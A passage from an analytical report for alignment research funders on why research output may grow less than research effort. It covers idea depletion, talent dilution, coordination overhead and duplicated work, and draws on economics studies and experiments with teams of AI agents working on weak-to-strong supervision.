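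This problem is extreme in the American productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, where research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations are therefore only about as useful as three for telling λ from β. Their best estimate of β is 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5, and they cannot rule out a λ of zero, at which research effort would have no effect. The heavy depletion that Bloom and colleagues found depends on their assumption that λ is one. Stockfish is more informative because its testing and efficiency were less closely correlated. An alignment funder would likewise learn more from an agenda whose staff had shrunk for a year or two than from one whose staff had grown steadily.

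For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of people who published on the subject. They started with very wide ranges for λ and β and narrowed them using that single observation. SAT solvers are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, and sample efficiency measures how little experience a system needs to learn a task. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

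| Area | Efficiency doubled every | λ/β | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.02 (0.21–3.91) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 0.65 (0.14–2.89) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.29 (0.25–4.95) |

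The last column matters for depletion. Since φ is 1 − β, the interval for computer vision runs from a φ of about 0.8, at which researchers gain a great deal from earlier work, to about −3, at which depletion is severe. The estimates for the other three areas are just as uncertain. Epoch AI wanted the ratio to judge whether AI systems that improve their own software would make progress accelerate. The ratio can help answer that question, but a high ratio does not show that easy problems remain.

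Even the ratio can be badly wrong if a funder simply divides the growth of output by the growth of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full series.

### Depletion in alignment

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for an alignment agenda. The nearest thing to evidence on the whole field is a remark by Wen and colleagues that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They add that working on well-specified problems takes time from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement more.

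The people who wrote this choose projects at a leading AI company, so they should know whether they are short of ideas. If the field had few good problems left, they would probably not describe a shortage of researchers as the bottleneck. But the remark comes from the introduction to a study that promotes automated researchers, and it includes no list or count of the directions and no comparison of their value with that of the directions Anthropic has already pursued. On the ranked list above, a team that has solved 100 problems still has as many left as it could want, but each is worth less than one point. The word "exciting" is not a measurement, though it does suggest that the remaining directions are worth more than that.

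Even taken at face value, it is evidence against depletion across the field, but it doesn't show whether any one agenda is depleted. For example, Anthropic could have dozens of promising directions and none in sparse coding.

A funder can test whether one agenda's easy problems are used up by asking its teams which projects they would start next if they had one more researcher. A blind panel can then score those proposals together with proposals from two or three years ago, but not with finished projects, because people already know whether those worked. For the debate agenda, the funder can start with the gaps that UK AISI listed in its safety case sketch and check how many of them have been closed, how long each took, and whether the gaps that have appeared since look any harder.

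## Testing whether later entrants are weaker

When a funder doubles the number of researchers working on an agenda, it hires people who did not get, or did not want, one of the original positions. Whether they are less able than the original researchers depends on why they did not join earlier.

### Who enters first

Economists analyse this with the Roy model, which goes back to a 1951 article by A. D. Roy. In the model, each person could earn one amount in research and another elsewhere, and takes the better-paid job. When research pay rises, it attracts people whose other offers used to be slightly better. The average ability of researchers can fall or rise, depending on whether these people are less or more able than those already in research.

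Suppose four candidates would produce one, two, three and four results a year. Each could earn $150,000 a year elsewhere, and a research group pays $45,000 per result. Only the most productive candidate joins, because only that candidate would earn more there ($180,000). If the group raises its rate to $80,000 per result, the next two also join, and the average falls from four results a year to three.

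Now suppose the group pays everyone the same salary, and the candidates' outside offers rise with their ability. The weakest has an offer of $80,000, and the others have offers of $120,000, $180,000 and $300,000. A salary of $100,000 attracts only the weakest candidate. A salary of $200,000 attracts three of them, and the average per hire rises from one result to two. A charity with a flat pay scale that competes with AI companies for staff may be in this position.

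### How fast the average can fall

If the most able people do enter first, the size of the loss depends on how rare they are. Suppose 10,000 people could work on an agenda and their yearly output follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2. One person in 100 then produces at least 10. If a funder hires the best 100, their average output is 20 and the least productive of them produces about 10. The marginal entrant is therefore half as productive as the average researcher, and with this distribution the ratio is the same however many people the funder hires.

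If the funder triples the headcount to 300, the weakest person hired produces 5.8 and the average falls 42 per cent to 11.5. Total output rises only 73 per cent, from 2,000 to 3,464. With P candidates and N positions, the total is 2√(PN), so it grows with the square root of headcount. Talent dilution alone therefore produces a λ of 0.5, even with no wasted meetings or duplicated projects.

The average in this formula depends on the number of candidates as much as on the number of positions. If both triple, the average stays at 20. A funder should therefore ask what share of the suitable people already work on the agenda. If an agenda grew because the whole field became better known, its average may not have fallen.

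Dilution is also milder when ability is less unequal. If output follows an exponential distribution instead, hiring 300 of the 10,000 rather than 100 lowers the average by only about 20 per cent. Nobody knows which case better describes alignment. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) notes that even for science as a whole, economists have struggled to estimate how productivity varies between researchers.

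Both calculations assume that the funder can rank the candidates perfectly. If it chose at random from the Pareto pool, the average would be 2 however many it hired. A funder that selects poorly would therefore see little dilution, but only because its first hires were hardly better than its later ones.

### American researchers since 1960

Ekerdt and Wu infer the ability of American researchers in 1960 from pay, because nobody measured it at the time. To identify researchers, they use a national survey of college graduates and select those in science and engineering jobs who report research or development as their main activity. The survey began in 1993, so for earlier years they apply each occupation's share of researchers to census data.

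By this measure, researchers rose from 0.6 per cent of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4 per cent in 2017. This happened because graduates rose from about 10 to 37 per cent of the labour force, even though the share of graduates who were researchers fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 per cent.

Ekerdt and Wu test whether people at the margin are weaker by comparing those who switch between research and other graduate jobs with those who stay. They assume that switchers were close to indifferent between the two. In surveys that followed the same people between 2010 and 2015, researchers who later left had earned 5.2 per cent less than researchers who stayed, after adjusting for gender, race and Hispanic origin. People who left other graduate jobs for research had earned 13.4 per cent more than those who stayed in them. The marginal researcher therefore seems to be weaker than the average researcher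 but stronger than the average graduate in another job.

Leavers earn less even among people aged 35 or under, so their younger age does not account for the gap.

The switchers show the direction of the effect, but its estimated size comes mostly from the spread of pay. When less able people enter a group, the gap between its best-paid and worst-paid members should widen. It did widen considerably after 1960, among both researchers and other graduates. Ekerdt and Wu derived the 49 per cent fall in ability up to 2017 from this widening. Their July 2026 version extends the data to 2021 and puts the fall at 52.6 per cent.

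Almost all of this comes from the expansion of college education. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability, because a smaller share of graduates went into research, and they were the better ones.

The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the whole increase in the spread of pay came from changes in who entered. Pay among graduates could also have become more unequal because new technology rewarded some skills much more than others. Based on the sensitivities that Ekerdt and Wu report, the estimated fall in ability would shrink to roughly 45 per cent if a tenth of the increase in both groups had another cause, and would be far smaller if half of it did.

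Their model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32 per cent larger if graduates' ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Carneiro and Lee separately estimated around 30 per cent, which provides some outside support.

An alignment funder should not assume that the average ability of its own researchers has fallen by half. It mostly recruits graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu found that selection among graduates had little effect. However, unlike American research as a whole, alignment has been taking a growing share of graduates. The evidence on switchers suggests that this would lower average ability, though a pay gap of 5 per cent is small compared with the gap of one half in the Pareto example. Pay may understate the difference in ability.

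### What falling ability does to growth forecasts

The estimated fall in ability has a large effect on φ. In Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 draft, the number of researchers grows by about 2.6 per cent a year. If productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year and λ is one, φ is 1 − 2.6/1.5, or about −0.7, which means heavy depletion. But a 49 per cent fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, so effective research effort grew by only 1.4 per cent a year. φ is then slightly above zero, which means the help from earlier results roughly balances depletion.

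Ekerdt and Wu's forecast is 1.85 times as high because the long-run growth rate in standard growth models is proportional to 1/(1 − φ). If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, predicted growth in income per person rises from 0.58 to 1.08 per cent. In the abstract of the current version, they still call the upward revisions substantial but give no single multiple. They attribute about half of the measured decline in research productivity to ability, so the other half still needs an explanation.

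### Test scores and patents

The July 2026 appendix also contains two checks that do not rely on pay. The better one uses the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an aptitude test taken by two groups of young Americans whom a national survey began following in 1979 and 1997. Ekerdt and Wu found that scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores than those in the earlier group. The scores of other workers did not change in this way.

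The result was the same among people who had spent more than half of their early working hours in science and engineering. People took the test near the start of their working lives, so neither a lack of research experience nor the growing amount that researchers have to learn can explain the lower scores. Still, an aptitude test is only a rough guide to who will do good research, and many scientists and engineers do no research.

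For the other check, they grouped inventors by the decade of their first American patent. They counted citations in the ten years after each patent and used only patents from the first ten years of an inventor's career. After adjustment for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 1990s received about 13 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap grew to about 30 per cent for those who started in the 2000s and 43 per cent for the 2010s.

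Technical field and the number of co-authors explain almost none of the gap in citations, but about 30 per cent of the gap in breakthrough patents between the 1980s and 2010s groups.

Ekerdt and Wu warn that inventors who started later may be less experienced rather than less able. In any given year, those who started later also have less experience. The year of a patent is the inventor's starting year plus the years of experience since then, so no statistical method can fully separate the effects of these three variables without a further assumption.

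All four groups averaged between 1.9 and 2.4 years of experience, which limits the problem. But if newcomers now need longer to become productive, some of the decline still reflects inexperience.

The patent result is also compatible with Fort and colleagues' finding that American firms now get more patents for their research spending, because inventors as a whole can become more productive while recent entrants lag behind the people who patent alongside them.

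### The Danish expansion of doctoral places

Denmark provides a more direct test. From 2002 its government required universities to admit more doctoral students, and their number rose from about 1,200 a year to about 2,400 in 2012. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, matched doctoral records to the intelligence tests that Danish men take at 18 for military service.

Before 2002, the average score of new doctoral students showed no clear trend. Afterwards it fell by about 0.6 percentile points a year, or some six points over the decade. Assuming the original 1,200 places still went to equally able students, the additional 1,200 students scored about 12 points below them on average. Expansion diluted talent, since the larger intakes produced fewer patents per person, but the extra places still added to the total number of patents.

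These data leave out women, and intelligence is only part of research ability. But Akcigit and colleagues found that people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to hold a patent, even among those with the same level of education. The timing also makes the result more convincing than the American estimate, since the scores began to fall when the number of places began to rise. However, the policy came with other research and education programmes, so the extra places may not account for the whole change.

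### Inexperience and mentoring

Newcomers often produce little at first because they are still learning. Their low output can look like low ability for a year or two, but it is temporary. The public tally of AI safety organisations suggests that the field grows by 21 per cent a year. If nobody leaves, about 17 per cent of researchers are then in their first year. If they produce half as much as their colleagues, average output is about 9 per cent lower than if all were experienced. On the same assumptions, if the number of researchers on an agenda doubles in a year, half of them are new and average output is 25 per cent lower.

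When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the share of newcomers stays the same. Inexperience can therefore explain a fall in output per person when growth speeds up, but not a fall that continues for years while the growth rate stays the same.

A funder can check whether later entrants are weaker by comparing them with earlier entrants at the same stage. Suppose experienced researchers produce 1.2 results a year and this year's entrants produce 0.6. If the people who entered three years ago also began at 0.6 and now produce 1.2, the funder should probably wait. If the earlier entrants began at 0.9, the later ones may be weaker, or they may have started on harder problems. Comparing each year's entrants with experienced researchers who worked on the same agenda in the same year helps remove the effect of harder problems.

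Comparing new researchers with experienced ones is biased, however, because the weaker members of the older intakes may have left. Yu, Marschke and colleagues found that the quality of researchers' work declines over a career, but that the decline is easy to overlook because more able authors have longer careers. Young researchers are therefore less able on average than older ones, which can happen even if every intake starts out equally good. To compare intakes fairly, a funder has to include everyone who entered and count the output of those who quit as zero.

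Newcomers can also do worse because each gets less help. If 20 experienced researchers each spend three hours a week on mentoring, 20 newcomers get three hours each but 60 newcomers get only one. Someone who would have learned to choose good problems in a year may then need two. The later intake looks weaker, although it would have done as well as the earlier one with the same supervision.

Comparing newcomers whose mentors had few students with those whose mentors had many would help to separate the effect of mentoring from that of ability. Mentors often choose their students, so the comparison is more reliable if the programme assigns students at random among suitable mentors. If the students who get more help catch up with earlier entrants, the funder should pay for more mentors before it raises its admission standard.

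### When the money goes into pay

The return on research spending can fall even if no weaker researchers join. Akcigit and colleagues cite Goolsbee (1998), who found that government support for R&D mostly raised scientists' pay. If the number of capable researchers can't grow quickly, employers with more money mainly bid against each other for the same people.

Suppose a funder spends $2 million on 20 researchers who each produce two results a year. It raises the budget to $3 million, but pay also rises, so the money pays for only 22 researchers at about $136,000 each. They produce 44 results. The first $2 million bought 20 results per million, while the extra million bought only four, even though the new researchers are as able as the original 20 and output per researcher has not changed.

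A funder should therefore look at how much pay has risen for people already working on the agenda. If their pay rose by a third and headcount hardly changed, stricter hiring will not help. Higher pay may eventually attract more people, but training takes years. Akcigit and colleagues also cite research finding that American states' R&D subsidies mainly drew scientists and research away from other states. Similarly, a funder that raises pay can add staff to its agenda while the field as a whole gains almost nobody.

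### How growth can attract abler people

One argument against talent dilution is that many able people are not doing research. Even among Danes who scored in the top 1 per cent on intelligence tests and whose fathers were in the richest 5 per cent, about 90 per cent did not start a doctorate. They could have afforded one, so they presumably preferred something else. A field that becomes better paid, more secure or more prestigious could attract some of these people, and they may be more able than those already in it.

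Lack of money keeps other able people out of research. Akcigit and colleagues found that the father's income affected the chance of starting a doctorate even among people with similar test scores. In their model, a government with a small budget should spend all of it on helping students pay for their education, and fund additional places only when its budget is much larger. This is because financial help brings in talented people from poor families, while additional places mostly go to people who were just below the old standard.

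An alignment funder could apply the same idea by paying for relocation, visas or a year of training before adding positions for people in its usual pool.

The Robbins Report made a similar argument in Britain in 1963. According to VoxEU, an outlet for economic research, it claimed that the country had large reserves of untapped ability, especially in poorer families, and rejected the fear that university expansion would lower the average ability of students. This was a forecast. The American estimates and Danish test scores suggest that average ability fell in the expansions they cover, although a new source of recruits can reduce the loss.

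Ekerdt and Wu estimated a fall of 37.6 per cent from 1970 to 2021. The estimate shrank to 31.7 per cent when they let average ability differ between immigrants and people born in the United States, because immigrants had become a larger share of researchers. They treat the lower figure as a bound at best, since it implies an implausibly large advantage for immigrants.

The evidence therefore supports dilution when a programme admits more people from the same pool under the same conditions, but it is much weaker when the programme grows by reaching people who could not or would not have applied before. A funder can find out which kind of growth occurred by asking recent entrants what they would have done without the position, what that alternative would have paid, and whether they had applied for similar work before. If many turned down well-paid jobs that demanded the same skills, growth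 has probably not lowered the standard of entrants.

### Entrants to alignment research

There appear to be no public data comparing the ability of people who entered alignment research in different years. Headcounts show that the field has grown, but not whether the newer researchers are weaker. The best sources would be training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. They may have records of who applied, how mentors rated the people admitted, and what those people did afterwards.

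Admission rates alone would not show whether later entrants are weaker. Suppose a programme first accepts 20 of 100 applicants and later 40 of 1,000. The rate falls from 20 to 4 per cent, but if publicity brought in 900 people with little relevant background, the additional 20 places may still have gone to people whom the programme would have rejected in its first year. A programme that gave every intake the same work test could compare the scores directly, as long as later applicants had not seen the questions.

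Mentor ratings are closer to research ability, but mentors tend to judge students against others in the same intake. A mentor who calls the best quarter "excellent" every year will never report a decline. A better method is to have several mentors rate anonymous project proposals from different years without knowing when each was written. The topics may still reveal the year, so the raters should judge how well the applicant reasoned about the problem rather than how new it was.

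Later output is the most useful evidence, but it takes the longest to arrive. A programme could count how many people from each intake were still doing alignment research after three years and have a panel rate their best work. It should include admitted people who never published. It should also allow for changes in the job market, because an able graduate may leave the field if few organisations are hiring that year.

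A funder considering more places needs to know about the marginal entrant, and comparing whole intakes gives only an average. A programme that ranks its applicants can follow the ten lowest-ranked people it admitted in each round. If they have produced about as much as the others after three years, adding another ten places would probably not lower the average much. If they have produced half as much, the programme is close to the Pareto example, and doubling it would raise output by about 41 per cent.

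## Testing whether coordination and duplicated work absorb the effort

Coordination overhead and duplicated work can lower a group's output per person even if every recruit is as able as the founders and plenty of good problems remain. A simple model of each loss shows how large it can become and what a funder should expect to see if it is the cause.

### Communication links and team size

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 10 has 45 pairs and a group of 50 has 1,225. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, attributes this quadratic growth in communication to Brooks's law, which comes from a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks. Programmers usually quote the law as a warning that adding people to a late project makes it later.

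The number of pairs does not show how much work a group loses. Suppose each colleague takes up a share c of a person's time, through meetings, messages and drafts to read. Each person then has 1 − c(n − 1) of the week left for research, and the group does the work of this many undisturbed researchers:

output = n(1 − c(n − 1))

Suppose each colleague takes up a fraction c of a person's working week. If c is 0.01, that is 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, so 10 people do the work of 9.1 people working alone, 20 do the work of 16.2, and 50 do the work of 25.5. Someone who joins a group of n adds 1 − 2cn, because the newcomer loses cn of a week to the group and the group loses the same total to the newcomer. The eleventh person therefore adds 0.8, the fifty-first adds nothing, and anyone hired after that lowers output. At the peak of about 50 people, each person spends only about half their time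 on research. If c is 0.02, output peaks at about 25 people.

In this model, λ falls as the group grows, from 0.89 at ten people to 0.58 at 30 and zero at about 50. A funder that estimated λ while the group was small would overestimate the gains from later hiring.

The funder can check the model against how people spend their time. In the earlier example, output rose from 40 to 50 results when an agenda grew from 20 researchers to 30. Overhead alone would explain this less-than-proportional rise if c were about 0.013, or half an hour a week per colleague. Coordination would have taken 24 per cent of each person's time before the expansion and 37 per cent afterwards. If calendars and time logs show a rise from 24 to only 26 per cent, most of the shortfall has another cause. Logs leave out some lost time, such as interruptions and waiting for a decision, and they count useful conversations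 as lost time, even those that save a colleague a month of work.

### Hierarchy and modular work

In the model, everyone talks to everyone, which few groups of 50 attempt. If the 50 people instead form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are ten pairs in each team and 45 among the leaders, which makes 145 links instead of 1,225. At the same cost per link, the group does the work of 47 people rather than 25.5. A hundred people in 20 such teams do the work of 92, whereas without teams they would do the work of one.

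Each leader in the group of 100 deals with 23 people, so a larger group would need another layer of management. If nobody deals with more than a fixed number of colleagues, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of staff, and coordination takes a roughly constant share of everyone's time.

These figures overstate the benefit of hierarchy, because a question from one team to another now passes through two leaders, who may misunderstand it or take a week to answer. The saving also depends on the work being modular, so that teams can work separately once they have agreed how the parts fit together. In alignment, one team can train models with hidden flaws while another builds tests to find them, and they may need to agree on little more than file formats and scoring. Five people working on a single proof can't divide it so easily. If they are split into separate teams, they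 will either keep talking to each other or make inconsistent assumptions that someone has to fix later.

### Several people on the same problem

Duplicated work needs a separate model. Suppose n researchers choose independently among m equally good problems. One researcher passes over a given problem with probability 1 − 1/m, so all of them do with probability (1 − 1/m)^n. The expected number of problems that somebody works on is therefore

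m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

With 50 researchers and 50 problems, this gives about 32 problems being worked on. Nobody works on the other 18, and 18 researchers add nothing new. Another 50 researchers would raise the number of problems being worked on by only about 12.

The formula is the same as for the coupon-collector model, but here everyone starts at once. To avoid duplicating work, researchers would need a list of what others are working on now, not a list of solved problems.

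The loss from duplication depends on the number of researchers per problem. With 500 equally good problems, the 50 researchers would cover about 48. Duplication therefore increases as good problems run out, and a funder that sees a lot of duplication should also check for depletion. Duplication is also worse when researchers prefer the same problems. If half of the 50 researchers choose among the five best-known problems and half among the other 45, they cover only about 24 of the 50 problems.

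Duplication wastes less effort when attempts often fail. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of success, independent of the others. Fifty researchers assigned a different problem each would solve 25 on average, while 50 who chose at random from the same 50 problems would solve about 20. Choosing at random therefore reduces the number of problems solved by 21 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when every attempt succeeds.

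A funder can estimate duplication by asking every team for short descriptions of its current projects and having an expert mark those that would answer the same question. Published papers are a poor substitute, because a team may drop its project and publish nothing if another team gets the result first. The funder should also ask whether the teams knew about each other, since some may be replicating a result on purpose.

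### Evidence from research groups and grants

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked leaders of British biology groups how many people worked with them and counted the papers each leader had published over about five years. The 398 groups they analysed averaged 7.3 members, including the leader, and 22 papers. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of papers against group size was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48 per cent more papers.

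Reading 0.57 as an estimate of λ could lead a funder to blame coordination when there may be no loss of efficiency. Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original figures and got 10.1 papers for the leader alone and 1.9 more for each added member. By that line, a group of four publishes 15.8 papers and a group of eight publishes 23.4, which is again 48 per cent more, although the eighth person adds as much as the second. A curved line did not fit significantly better. Cook and colleagues conclude that the leader contributes more than anyone else, so output per person falls in a larger group even if nobody becomes less efficient.

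A slope below one therefore does not by itself establish overhead, but the straight line is only weak evidence that overhead is small. Most groups had fewer than ten members, and with c at 0.01 a group of seven would lose only 6 per cent of its time. That loss would be hard to detect, since group size explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in papers.

The comparison is also between different leaders. Abler leaders may attract more staff, which would hide losses from size. The leaders reported their group size on one day, while the papers covered five years. The average paper had 9.3 authors, so several groups could count the same paper. Each post-doc added about 3.5 papers and each doctoral student about 1.5, so a group that grew mainly by taking on students would seem less productive per person because of its size.

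Other studies disagree even about whether returns rise or fall with size. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 42 papers. Fifteen found increasing returns to size, nine found diminishing returns and seven found constant returns. Three found that returns rose and then fell, and eight had no clear result. Nine of the 15 papers with increasing returns studied whole universities or institutes, which may gain from sharing equipment and administration. Among the 12 papers on research teams, three found increasing returns, three diminishing and three constant.

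Few studies include enough large groups to identify the group size at which output peaks. In *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*, the estimated number of publications peaked at group sizes above six, but at most about 10 per cent of professors at any rank worked in groups of six or more.

Studies of grants have found diminishing returns more consistently, but grants pay for more than staff. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec between 1998 and 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. Researchers with twice as much grant money published 14 to 25 per cent more papers, depending on the field.

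These figures are sensitive to a few unusual researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed statistical outliers, the increase in natural sciences and engineering went from 25 to 90 per cent. The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in that field, who received about 40 times as much money as the others but published only about five times as many papers. Many of them were deans or heads of department, who may put their names on applications while colleagues do the research.

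The researchers with the largest grants also tended to be older, and the analysis did not adjust for age, role or team size. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that large projects need more coordination, but they also mention time spent writing applications and a tendency to reward past success. Their results therefore support spreading money more widely only if the researchers who would receive it are about as good as those who have it now.

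### Large teams and large fields

Team size may also change the kind of research people do. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. It classed a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later papers usually cite both. The version published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million items.

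In the earlier version, average disruption fell steadily with every added team member. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for their content. This comparison removes fixed differences in ability, but the same scientist may work alone on speculative ideas and join large teams for projects that already have a plan.

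The result was challenged again in October 2026, when Huang and Xie pointed out in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams cite more references. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them, which lowers the index whether or not the paper was disruptive. When they randomly deleted references so that papers from teams of every size had equally long lists, disruption rose with team size. An earlier study, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), also found that disruption rose with team size after adjustment, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25.

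In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding, which Wu had also worked on. They compared papers with the same number of references and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers among the 5 per cent with the lowest disruption scores. This test covers only the lowest scores, whereas Huang and Xie compared averages, so both results could be correct. Neither group measured how much work a team gets from each member, so a funder cannot use their results to judge coordination overhead.

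Crowding can also affect a whole field, even when its teams are small. Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They argue that when researchers have too many new papers to read, they rely on the famous ones, and new ideas struggle to get attention. In fields that published 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25, and 49 per cent of papers had a positive disruption score. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74 and the share was 13 per cent.

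Large fields are often old, and old fields may have settled on their main ideas for good reasons. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjust for the calendar year and still find an effect of field size. A tenfold increase in papers stabilised the ranking of the most-cited papers about as much as 15 years of a field's ageing. They also find that the same authors cited famous papers more often when their field was larger. But they concede that they cannot rule out other causes. The fall in disruption may partly reflect longer reference lists, though that objection does not apply to the ranking.

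An alignment agenda with 50 to 100 researchers is at or below the small end of these data. Its papers may still compete for attention with the much larger machine learning literature. A funder could test this by asking researchers on the agenda which recent results from other teams they know.

### Time spent catching up

Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, show how a growing community can slow itself down even without meetings or duplicated projects. In their model, each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts once per unit of time on average. Researchers who are behind use their turn to copy the most advanced colleague's knowledge, while those at the front add one new step.

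With N researchers, the front advances by about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, so quadrupling the number of researchers from 100 to 400 only doubles its speed, from about 8 steps to 16. Because the front moves faster, everyone has to catch up more often, and the share of turns that produce something new falls from about 8 to 4 per cent.

The model gives a λ of 0.5 even with equally able researchers and no depletion. Nunn and colleagues therefore offer its mechanism as another possible reason for the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. Unlike the burden of knowledge, the loss in the model would shrink if people left the field.

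The result depends on everyone knowing who is ahead. If researchers cannot tell, and copy colleagues at random for a fixed share of their time, progress never exceeds a certain speed no matter how many people join. Good surveys and prompt publication could therefore help a large community more than a small one.

However, the model places all knowledge on a single line, so researchers cannot advance in different directions. Nunn and colleagues think a branching tree would be more realistic. An agenda with many branches would probably lose less, because people working on one branch don't need to keep up with all the others.

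### Estimates of λ

Some people who forecast AI progress put λ near 0.4, and others see evidence for values as low as 0.2. Critics reply that such values imply large teams achieve absurdly little. At a λ of 0.4, a company's 1,000 researchers would progress only 16 times as fast as one average researcher, and at 0.2 only four times as fast.

The reply is convincing for the full range from one person to 1,000, but a λ of 0.4 could still be right for expanding a group that is already large. With that value, 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 who work 2.5 times as fast, which is plausible. In the team-size model, λ is close to one for a small group and falls as the group grows, so no single value has to fit the whole range. Some who reject 0.4 for the full range find it plausible for a large group, though their own guess is about 0.55.

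The disagreement is partly about what λ includes. Someone who holds total computing power fixed will estimate a lower λ than someone who assumes each new researcher gets as much computing power as the existing ones.

A λ near 0.5 can also have different causes. Talent dilution alone gives 0.5 in the Pareto example, and the catching-up model gives the same value without any dilution. A funder that measures a λ of 0.5 in its own agenda would know roughly how much it loses by growing, but not whether coordination causes the loss.

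### The limit on useful parallel work

The idea production function assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Trammell gives the example of a project to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they still have to find, implement and test improvements.

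Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment available or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example of this technology is the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. If current methods let up to 60 people work usefully on a research agenda at once, a sixty-first adds nothing until someone finds a better way to organise the work. Progress is also limited because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which better coordination would not change.

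Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit has. The limit could matter much more if AI systems take over research and their number grows faster than the means of coordinating them. By the same reasoning, a research agenda with 50 to 100 human researchers is more likely to suffer from ordinary overhead and duplication than from a hard limit, but nobody has measured where that limit lies.

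Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. They could then see at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or slow each other down, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

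The experiment should largely separate the effects of depletion from those of crowding, because every population starts with the same unsolved problem. But a larger population will reach harder improvements sooner, so some depletion would still look like crowding. Researchers could avoid this by also recording how long each population takes to reach the same training efficiency. If 200 agents with twice the computing power take half as long as 100 agents, doubling the population has not made each agent less productive.

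## What teams of identical AI agents show

Experiments with identical AI agents can rule out talent dilution as a cause of diminishing returns. An AI agent is a language model that can write and run code and work through a long task by itself. A laboratory can run as many copies as it can pay for, and the tenth is as able as the first, so lower ability cannot explain why the tenth adds less. The easy improvements may be gone, or the tenth copy may be repeating another copy's work, spending its time on the others' messages, or waiting for computing power.

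Researchers can also give several teams the same unsolved problem and start each from the beginning, which a funder can't do with people. The copies have equal ability, but their results still vary by chance. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 copies of one model separately on a machine-learning task scored out of 100. The copies averaged 52 points, with a standard deviation of 12. A single run at each team size is therefore weak evidence, and some of the studies below have only one run per size.

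### Nine agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

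Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could post its findings to a shared forum and copy the others' code.

Wen and colleagues then compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent on one team a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and gave the other team none. The team without starting points improved more slowly and finished lower. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it ended at almost three times the human score, which means a little below 0.7.

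To see why, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and tracked their diversity using Shannon entropy, which is zero when every idea belongs to one family and rises as the ideas spread out. When the agents all had the same starting point, diversity collapsed quickly as they crowded into a few families. One common choice was self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Agents with different starting points stayed spread out.

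The two teams had the same ability and size and worked on the same problem, so duplicated work is the most likely reason for the gap between them. The evidence is not conclusive, because there was only one team of each kind. In addition, people wrote the starting points, which may have contained useful hints as well as variety.

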